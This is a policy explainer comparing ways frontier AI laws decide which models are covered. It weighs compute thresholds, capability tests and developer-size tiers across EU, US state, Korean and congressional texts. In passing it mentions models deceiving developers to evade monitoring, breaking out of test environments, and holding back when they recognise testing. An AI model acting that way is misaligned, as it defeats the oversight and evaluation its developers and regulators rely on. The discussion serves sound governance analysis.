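# Choosing regulatory triggers for frontier AI that survive rapid technical change

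## What a regulatory trigger does and which ones are in force

A regulatory trigger is the test in a law that determines whether a duty applies to a given model, product or firm. Laws aimed at frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, need a trigger to separate those models from the many thousands of ordinary ones. A single frontier model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and only a few companies have the money and chips to build one from scratch. Since 2023, governments in Europe, Asia and the United States have written rules for these models because they fear that one could help somebody make a weapon, mount a large cyberattack or escape its developer's control.

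Many older laws use triggers. In Britain, a driver who passes the ordinary car test may drive a van of up to 3.5 tonnes and needs a further test for anything heavier. The rule is meant to limit the damage an unskilled driver can do with a large vehicle. Nobody can measure that risk in advance, but weight is easy to measure, so the law uses it as a proxy, or stand-in, for the risk. Technical change can make a proxy less accurate. Batteries are heavy, so some electric vans exceeded 3.5 tonnes although they were no bigger than their diesel equivalents, and the government had to raise the limit for them to 4.25 tonnes.

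Lawmakers regulating AI need proxies even more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This definition is clear about what the bill is meant to prevent, but it would make a poor trigger because neither a company nor an official can measure that risk in a half-finished model.

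Drafters base regulatory triggers on things they can observe. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation used in training. A capability trigger depends on tests of what the model can do. An entity-based trigger depends on the developer's size, for example its revenue or research spending, and a deployment-scale trigger depends on how many people use the product.

### Coverage, duty and the power to revise

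The drafter of a frontier AI law can decide separately whom the law covers, what they must do, and who may later change the threshold for coverage, but arguments about these laws often confuse the three. For example, a developer who calls a threshold "too strict" may object to the paperwork it triggers rather than the threshold itself, and a critic who calls it "out of date" may accept the current number but worry that only a legislature can change it.

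The FRONTIER Act uses a compute threshold to decide whether a model counts as a frontier model. Capability matters only afterwards, as part of the duty. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets its own risk thresholds and how it assesses whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. A model below the compute threshold would not require this assessment, however dangerous it was, so the bill is not a capability-based law even though the duty concerns capability.

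Legislatures have also assigned the power to revise thresholds in different ways. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, while California's statute requires only an annual reassessment. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This power is part of the rulemaking authority that *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls "narrow."

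A trigger that is good enough for a light duty may be too crude for a heavy one. Covering a harmless model wastes some staff time if the duty is to publish a document, but it can hold up a product for months if the duty is to obtain a licence before release.

### Three forms of duty

Regulators have long distinguished duties by their form. A design standard prescribes the equipment or method, such as seat belts in every car. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method open. For example, a fire door must hold back flames for thirty minutes, whatever it is made from. A management-system mandate requires a firm to write, follow and document its own plan for finding and controlling risks, as when a restaurant has to work out where its food could spoil, decide what to do about it and keep a log of refrigerator temperatures.

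Frontier AI law so far consists mostly of management-system mandates. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, even as the political mood has turned against regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank wary of heavy regulation, gives a reason for starting with transparency: the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

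The same distinction is useful for comparing triggers. A compute threshold depends on how a developer made a model, much as a design standard depends on equipment and method. A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, so it shares the strengths and measurement problems of performance standards. If every sizeable developer must keep its own risk plan, the exact threshold matters less, because developers can adapt their plans while the threshold stays fixed. Decades of experience with the three forms in other industries are therefore relevant to choosing triggers as well as duties.

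### What the laws count

Nearly all frontier AI laws start with a threshold on training compute, which is all the computation used to make a model. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute can include later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. The thresholds now in law exclude inference compute, which is the computation the finished model uses to answer a request or carry out a task.

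The figure in most American texts is 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would take more than 3,000 years to perform that many. Thirty thousand of these chips running at full speed would take about 39 days.

This figure entered American policy with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models above it. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which its drafters thought might be dangerous at a smaller scale. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 critique of existing definitions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure remained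 in use.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest rules apply only to "large" developers, those with $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act originally set a floor of $100 million in compute cost and also covered distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, and Illinois then adopted a matching definition in SB 315. Developers now face one definition in all three states, but New York lost a provision aimed at models that acquire their abilities cheaply.

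The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. A model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can rebut that presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. California's law does not allow developers to make this argument. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would start out covered by the European regime but by none of the three American ones.

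South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP.

| Law or bill | Status, December 2026 | Who falls under it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Models above 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; strictest rules at $500 million revenue | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reporting |
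| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; amended March 2026 | As in California | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reporting |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | As in California | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reporting |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | AI systems at or above 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and reduction, incident response |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological sequence models | Reporting to the federal government |
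| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill; sponsor has since revised it | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Published framework and yearly audit for large developers; outside assessment for very large ones |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | "Frontier" developers, in the sponsors' description | Government testing before deployment, binding safety standards |
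| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers of the "most advanced" AI, in the sponsor's description | Approval before release |

### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals mainly by the powers they would create. Each would establish a regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and an authority to block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws. They differ in how much of a burden they would place on covered companies.

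The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including models meant only for internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime that requires approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

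The version of the FRONTIER Act that reached the House in July combines a compute threshold with entity-based triggers in three tiers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative record, dates its introduction to 23 July and lists Representative Jay Obernolte as lead sponsor, joined by Trahan. The lowest tier, frontier developer, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must also have had gross revenues above $50 million and AI-related development spending of at least $1 billion over the preceding 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

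The July bill's revenue requirement of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, which many small software companies exceed. Whether a developer counts as large therefore depends mainly on the spending requirement, about $333 million a year. California's test is based on revenue alone. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on research and had $100 million in revenue over three years would be large under the July bill but would escape California's heavier duties. If it sold nothing, it would avoid the upper tiers of both regimes, because the bill requires a developer to meet both the revenue and spending requirements. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defended the link to research investment as a way to spare "smaller innovators".

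An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws, by contrast, apply a revenue test only to large frontier developers. By July the drafters had moved the $50 million test up a tier, so the lowest tier now covered a small company with a very large model, which the earlier draft would have left out.

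The sponsors of the other two proposals announced them in broader terms. In a news release carried by the Targeted News Service, Schiff promised oversight of the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) referred to "frontier labs". A company with a mid-sized model cannot tell from these phrases whether it needs a licence, so the coverage clause has to settle that. The clause matters more in these two proposals than in the state laws because the duties it triggers are much heavier.

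### The case for regulating only uses

Some people think the law should regulate only what people do with AI, not the models themselves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued along these lines in 2024 against an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, saying that safety depends on the application, much as an electric motor can drive a kitchen blender or a guided bomb. The same model may help one person with homework and another with fraud, and its developer cannot foresee every use. Laws against fraud and discrimination already reach many of the harms. Rules on use also avoid the problem of setting a threshold, since a hiring tool can discriminate whatever its training compute. And they spare developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from liability for what strangers do with them. Several American rules already work this way, including Colorado's statute on automated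 decisions. The main reply is that some of the gravest dangers arise before there is any use to regulate, or come from users who will ignore the law. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts as critical safety incidents the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. All of these can happen inside the company before any customer uses the model. Jacobs made a similar point when she said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The reply is strong for this narrow class of dangers but weak for the rest, which is a reason to have both kinds of rule and to keep the model-level kind narrow.

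### Two ways to fail, and three tests

A trigger can cover too much or too little. One that covers too much requires frameworks, audits and reports from developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and it diverts regulators' attention to cases that don't need it. The Center for Data Innovation expects the 10^26 threshold to cover too much. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to cross it, and the research group Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

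A growing count of covered models proves that a threshold is too broad only if the added models are harmless. If the law is meant to cover only the few leading models, 200 is far too many. But if it is meant to cover models that could help kill 50 people, and 200 models can do that, it should cover all 200, including those that are years behind the leaders by then. The EU's definition leans toward the relative approach because it measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, while the American definitions of catastrophic risk are absolute. Much of the disagreement over whether thresholds are outdated depends on which approach the law should take, and few of the texts make that choice explicit.

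A trigger can also cover too little and miss a dangerous model. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. Distillation and methods that shrink a finished model preserve much of a large model's behaviour with a fraction of the computation. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do much of their computing at inference. In each case, two models of equal ability can end up under different rules. This error is harder to see than the first, because an over-regulated company complains to its legislator, while a dangerous model below the threshold may attract no notice until something goes wrong.

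Three tests make it possible to compare triggers by how well they avoid these errors over time.

**Resistance to gaming.** Gaming means meeting the letter of a rule, or staying just outside it, without the conduct the rule was meant to produce. A trigger's resistance to gaming depends on how much a firm would have to give up to escape the law. A trigger is sound if the firm would have to build a less dangerous model, but not if it could simply move a contract to a subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act addresses some of this by counting a developer's revenue and spending together with those of its affiliates, and over 36 months, so that neither a reorganization nor one weak year takes a company out of its tier.

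**Ease of revision** covers who can change the threshold, how quickly, and in which direction. Going back to the legislature is slow even when legislators are keen. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill's seven-week path from discussion draft to introduction, but by early December the bill had been revised and still was not law. But if an official can change the threshold quickly, companies will lobby that official, and developers planning a training run a year ahead will not know which rules will apply.

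**Fit with risk.** A trigger fits the risk when it covers the dangerous models and no others. The FRONTIER Act directs the regulator to aim for almost exactly this, by setting thresholds that include the models and developers that "present catastrophic risk" and exclude the rest. The goal is sound, but carrying it out assumes that someone can already tell which models are dangerous, and a regulator who could do that reliably would have little need for a proxy.

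The tests conflict with one another. A measurement of dangerous capabilities should fit the risk better than a count of operations, but the developer usually knows the model best and may run the measurement itself, which gives it room to influence the result. A count of operations is harder to fake. Revenue is the easiest of the three to verify, because accountants already audit it for other reasons, but it is the least connected to what a model can do.

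## The case for training compute as the first filter

A compute threshold is attractive mainly because a regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law and AI, reaches much the same conclusion. Both works concede that compute is a poor measure of danger, but defend it as the best available way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look.

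### Why compute is a useful signal

The argument starts from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its error. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its "loss" measures how wrong those predictions are. When developers add compute, along with more data and a larger model, the loss on unseen text falls smoothly. Practical abilities also grow, but less predictably. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped well above chance. Greater ability makes a model more useful to an attacker and encourages more people to rely on it.

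Heim and Koessler describe how compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the errors add up, so they call compute a "very crude proxy".

Training compute is more useful as a filter for its timing than for its precision. A developer can calculate the compute for a training run from the planned size of the model and its dataset, and companies do this anyway because a large run ties up thousands of chips. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimate that developers know one to three weeks before the main run begins that a model will cross a threshold. The law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. A capability test comes too late for that, and user numbers exist only after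 release.

Outsiders can also check the figure. Cloud companies that rent out chips already record how many a customer used and for how long, so they could confirm a total without seeing the model's design or data. But Erben and colleagues point out that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, that some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, and that a determined developer could split a run among several providers. Verification looks technically manageable, but European officials would need American cooperation for much of it.

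Staying under a compute threshold also means accepting a weaker model, because less compute produces a less capable model with a given training method. A developer facing a benchmark trigger, by contrast, might lower the test score without making the model less capable. More efficient training methods can put a capable model below the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler regard such methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but the regulator misses the model either way.

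Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and of 10^25 at about $7 million. These figures cover only chip rental for the final run, at a price they call optimistic. The exemption will protect fewer small developers as chips improve and more of them can afford such runs.

### What the threshold should decide

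Heim and Koessler think training compute should trigger scrutiny but should generally not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. Cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse.

If a model crosses the threshold during training, the developer notifies the regulator, secures the weights and tests whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen. If it could, the developer must add safeguards against that use. If the tests find no dangerous abilities, the developer can drop its initial precautions. Similarly, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a pollutant at a contaminated site exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full risk assessment.

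Heim and Koessler would also keep compute out of most AI law. They think rules on hiring discrimination should depend on how a system is used, and copyright and privacy rules should cover general-purpose models of every size.

If crossing the compute threshold initially triggers only scrutiny, a harmless model above it faces little burden, but a dangerous model below it is still never tested. A heavier proposal in Congress, such as the MONITOR Act's licence requirement, would fit this argument only if the tests, rather than the amount of training compute, decided whether the developer got the licence.

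### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

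Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a real model of about this size. Erben and colleagues compared the formula's result for it with a more detailed calculation that allowed for long passages of text. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25, only about 6% less than the detailed calculation's 4.06 × 10^25.

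The other method calculates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak, that cluster would finish training the example model in about 64 days. The share of peak speed is the uncertain factor, since large runs typically achieve between 20% and 60%. In 23 comparisons, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

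The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models let developers choose how they estimate training compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The example model would stay between the EU and Californian thresholds even if its estimate were off by that much. But a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

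The formula needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold. That count is accurate, but it understates the model's ability because mixture-of-experts designs save computation while largely preserving ability.

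### What belongs in the total

The formula covers one training run on one dataset. Developers also generate data, abandon runs, train helper models and combine finished ones, and a law that refers only to "training compute" lets them decide how much of this work to count. The EU AI Act gives some direction in its recitals, which count activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

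The general rule in the Commission's guidelines is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are non-binding, as Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* points out, but they show how the Commission, which has been able to fine developers since August 2026, interprets the law.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a wider rule, which would count everything a developer spends on the project except freely available resources and work that only reduces risk.

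| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count |
| Failed or abandoned runs | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Count | Count, including the model's own attempts | Count |
| Merged models | Count the compute behind all the weights | Count a shared base once and add the rest | Count, except models others released freely |
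| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Training that only makes a model safer | Count | Count | Leave out, with a justification |

**Synthetic data** is training material that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Erben and colleagues would also exempt reusable private data, because it resembles a human-written dataset and a company that makes its own should not be treated worse than one that buys it. Under the Commission's exemption, it seems a developer could remove its own synthetic data from the count by publishing it. To prevent this kind of manoeuvre, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the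 same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

**Failed runs** are more sharply disputed. The Commission excludes experiments whose only contribution is what people learn from them, and Erben and colleagues treat abandoned branches as general research. Casper and colleagues reply that developers sometimes train several versions and keep the best. The Commission's reasoning on synthetic data supports Casper and colleagues' view. If 90 discarded samples count because the developer needed them to find the best 10, nine discarded versions of a model should count for the same reason. Exploratory research is different because its results may contribute to many later models, and nobody can accurately divide the compute among them.

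The choice of counting rule can matter far more in reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at a task may take much more computation than the parameter updates that follow. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total. The Commission has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, but the attempts fit its rule on private synthetic data. It excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score the attempts.

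Expert advice on which training stages to count has already changed once. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute. A year later, Heim co-authored the Erben study, which also counts later stages. By then, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model after pre-training. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

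**Merged models** combine the parameters of several earlier ones. Suppose a developer combines five models into one mixture-of-experts model, and each was trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. The Commission's rule adds these up to 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which would leave the new model below the threshold. They worry that adding everything would overstate the gain in ability, but they concede that a developer could hide compute if only the largest component counts. The Commission's approach is safer for a first filter, because the EU lets a developer argue afterwards that its model is less capable than the total implies.

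A related problem arises when one company modifies another's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek's later training of R1 used about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. An outside company that did the same to another company's base model would have fallen below the threshold, even though that training gave R1 its reasoning ability.

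Casper and colleagues would require developers to submit an itemized report, like a company's financial accounts, justifying each estimate and exemption. They cite DeepSeek's V3, whose reported direct cost of under $6 million excluded the training of R1, the stronger model that helped teach it. To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of the total. For a project whose chips alone cost tens of millions of dollars, the itemized report seems worth the expense, because regulators could see when an exempt activity was growing, which they couldn't see from a single total.

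### The objection that compute is a poor guide to risk

Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to measure, however accurately regulators count it. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer, at the time. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) restates the essay for policymakers, so the two works present one argument, not independent findings.

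Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters, and Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Hooker credits cleaner data, better training techniques, and methods that use more computation when the model answers.

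These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they compare only parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of training data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 680 billion. Many of the comparisons also set a newer model against an older one. They do show that a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, so the level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to rises over time.

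Cohere adds that capability is a poor guide to harm. It compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage may power a refrigerator or run through a dangling live wire. A model that searches historical records poses different risks from a similar one that summarizes hospital notes. Hooker also notes that toxic output and leaks of private data occur in models far below 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler largely agree and would leave such harms to other rules. The remaining dispute is about large-scale dangers, where a model's abilities matter more.

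Hooker's stronger criticism is that no government has justified its number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can show that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26. Erben and colleagues agree that clearer reasons are needed, and they would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising the EU figure to 10^26 for that purpose. The EU's definition already leans toward this relative approach, which makes a number easier to justify because it doesn't have to match any level of danger.

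Events since 2024 have also supported Hooker's claim that the relationship between compute and capabilities is changing. Heim and Koessler expected any change to be gradual, but Erben and colleagues wrote the next year that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had already weakened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to this form of governance.

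Defenders of compute thresholds answer that no other measure is available so early. Hooker recommends an index of several performance measures, with a cut-off that changes with each year's models, but officials couldn't score a model until it had been trained. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first.

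This is a good reason to watch the largest training runs for dangers nobody has seen before. Watching them helps much less once a danger is known and models trained with less compute begin to pose it too. Heim and Koessler recognize this problem and want regulators to add other measures as compute becomes a worse guide to risk. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can already designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it first has to find out that they do.

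## The case for triggering on measured capabilities

Frontier AI laws exist because of what models can do, so a capability trigger follows the risk however the developer built the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example of a model that a compute threshold would have missed. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed the same month, would almost certainly not have covered it, because the bill applied only above 10^26 operations. A trigger based on coding ability would have treated o1-mini like any larger model with the same score.

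A capability trigger also spares developers whose models are large but harmless, and legislators don't have to amend it whenever training methods change. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write a definition based on the capabilities that make catastrophic harm possible, and to update it regularly. Congress would set the purpose, and CAISI would choose the capabilities and tests after consulting companies.

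The EU AI Act already targets "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It uses its compute threshold only to presume that a model has them.

### Building the trigger

Developers have already done much of the design work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 developers, most of which describe dangerous levels of capability against which developers compare test results. OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability is one example.

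The first step is to name a threat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model makes possible, either by helping less skilled attackers or by increasing the damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write out scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and the likely harm. Companies can then look for the stage where help from AI would matter most. If a criminal gang can already write convincing emails but can't find unknown flaws in a hospital's software, the tests should focus on whether the model can find such flaws.

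Next, the drafter defines a level of capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model and, for a Critical model, during development as well.

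Such capability levels are hard to word. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High level vague and points out that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates their work. A statute triggered only by automation would miss a model that made every human attacker ten times as productive.

A common capability test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Success doesn't prove that the model could break into a bank's systems, so the score is still a proxy for real-world capability, though a closer one than training compute. OpenAI adds expert judgement to its test results partly for this reason.

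Testers then have to bring out the model's full ability, because a single plain request shows only the minimum it can do. They can give it tools, allow repeated attempts, let it reason for longer or train away its refusals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss model, it studied the effects of fine-tuning the model to be more dangerous, and outside experts commented on drafts of the assessment. A law would have to set a minimum effort for testers. Otherwise, a model that solves 10% of the tasks on a budget of $1 each and 60% on a budget of $1,000 each would fall under the law or outside it depending on what the tester spent. A model may also hold back if it recognises that it is being tested.

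Regulators who set a pass mark must also decide whether an uncertain result counts as reaching it. Suppose the mark is 65% and a model solves 60 tasks out of 100. If the tasks are a fair sample of the skill, the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, so the result doesn't show that it is below the mark. OpenAI faced this kind of uncertainty in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. As Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, the company's preliminary evaluations showed so much progress that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI announced this and said it had rated earlier models only High. Under a rule that required proof of the capability, the same evidence would probably have left Astra at High too.

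A safety margin allows for models improving between tests. On one capture-the-flag exercise, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A regulator that tested every six months against a threshold of 70% could have seen no cause for concern in one test and a model over the threshold in the next. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High level. Google DeepMind (2025) runs early-warning evaluations and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. A wide margin will cover some models that never become dangerous, so it suits duties that a developer can easily drop later.

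Finally, the law must specify who runs the tests and when. Developers mostly test their own models. If the law relied on those tests, developers could influence their legal status through every choice described above. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Developers also set many of the terms of access, which may discourage outside evaluators from publishing harsh findings. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to obtain external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Tests must also be repeated, because new software around a model or further training can change its abilities within weeks of an assessment.

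### Absolute and relative levels

OpenAI's levels are absolute, so a model that can automate attacks on defended networks is High regardless of how it compares with other models. The EU's definition is relative, and so is the Frontier Model Forum's, which Brundage and colleagues quote. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

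The choice matters most for models that are dangerous but no longer new. Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027 with a record score of 80 on a hacking test. In March 2028, another company finishes a model that also scores 80 and does no better on anything else. The Forum's definition would leave out the second model because it doesn't outperform the first, which has been on the market for 14 months. An absolute threshold of 75 would cover both. The second model may be somewhat less dangerous if defenders have used those months to repair their software, but that argument is much weaker for biological weapons because people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed like a software flaw.

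A relative threshold spares officials from proving where danger begins, and it keeps the number of covered models fairly small without anyone revising a figure. But a developer can't be sure of its status in advance, because that depends on what its rivals release. Brundage and colleagues point out that if progress slowed, very few models would count as frontier models, although the leading ones would be as capable as ever. They also warn that a model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests. They suggest several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular risks, any one of which would be enough for a model to be covered.

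The Center for Data Innovation's proposal combines an absolute standard with a relative one. It would base the definition on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, but it would also limit the category to a relatively small number of models. CAISI could not do both once many models had those capabilities. One solution is to use a relative level to decide which models need the broadest testing and absolute levels to decide which need safeguards.

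### How the US pre-release review decides which models count

The United States adopted a capability trigger for a voluntary programme in June 2026. President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed several agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capability and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

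The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House completed the accompanying framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the choice of covered models among the matters still unclear. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework apparently doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" clearly. Whether a model is state-of-the-art depends on how it compares with other models, while national security risk is an absolute test, so a dangerous model that was a year behind the leaders might not count.

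Excluding open models undermines the main argument for a capability trigger, which is that equally capable models should be treated the same. An open-weight model with the same hacking skill as a closed one escapes review, even though its developer cannot recall it once people have downloaded it.

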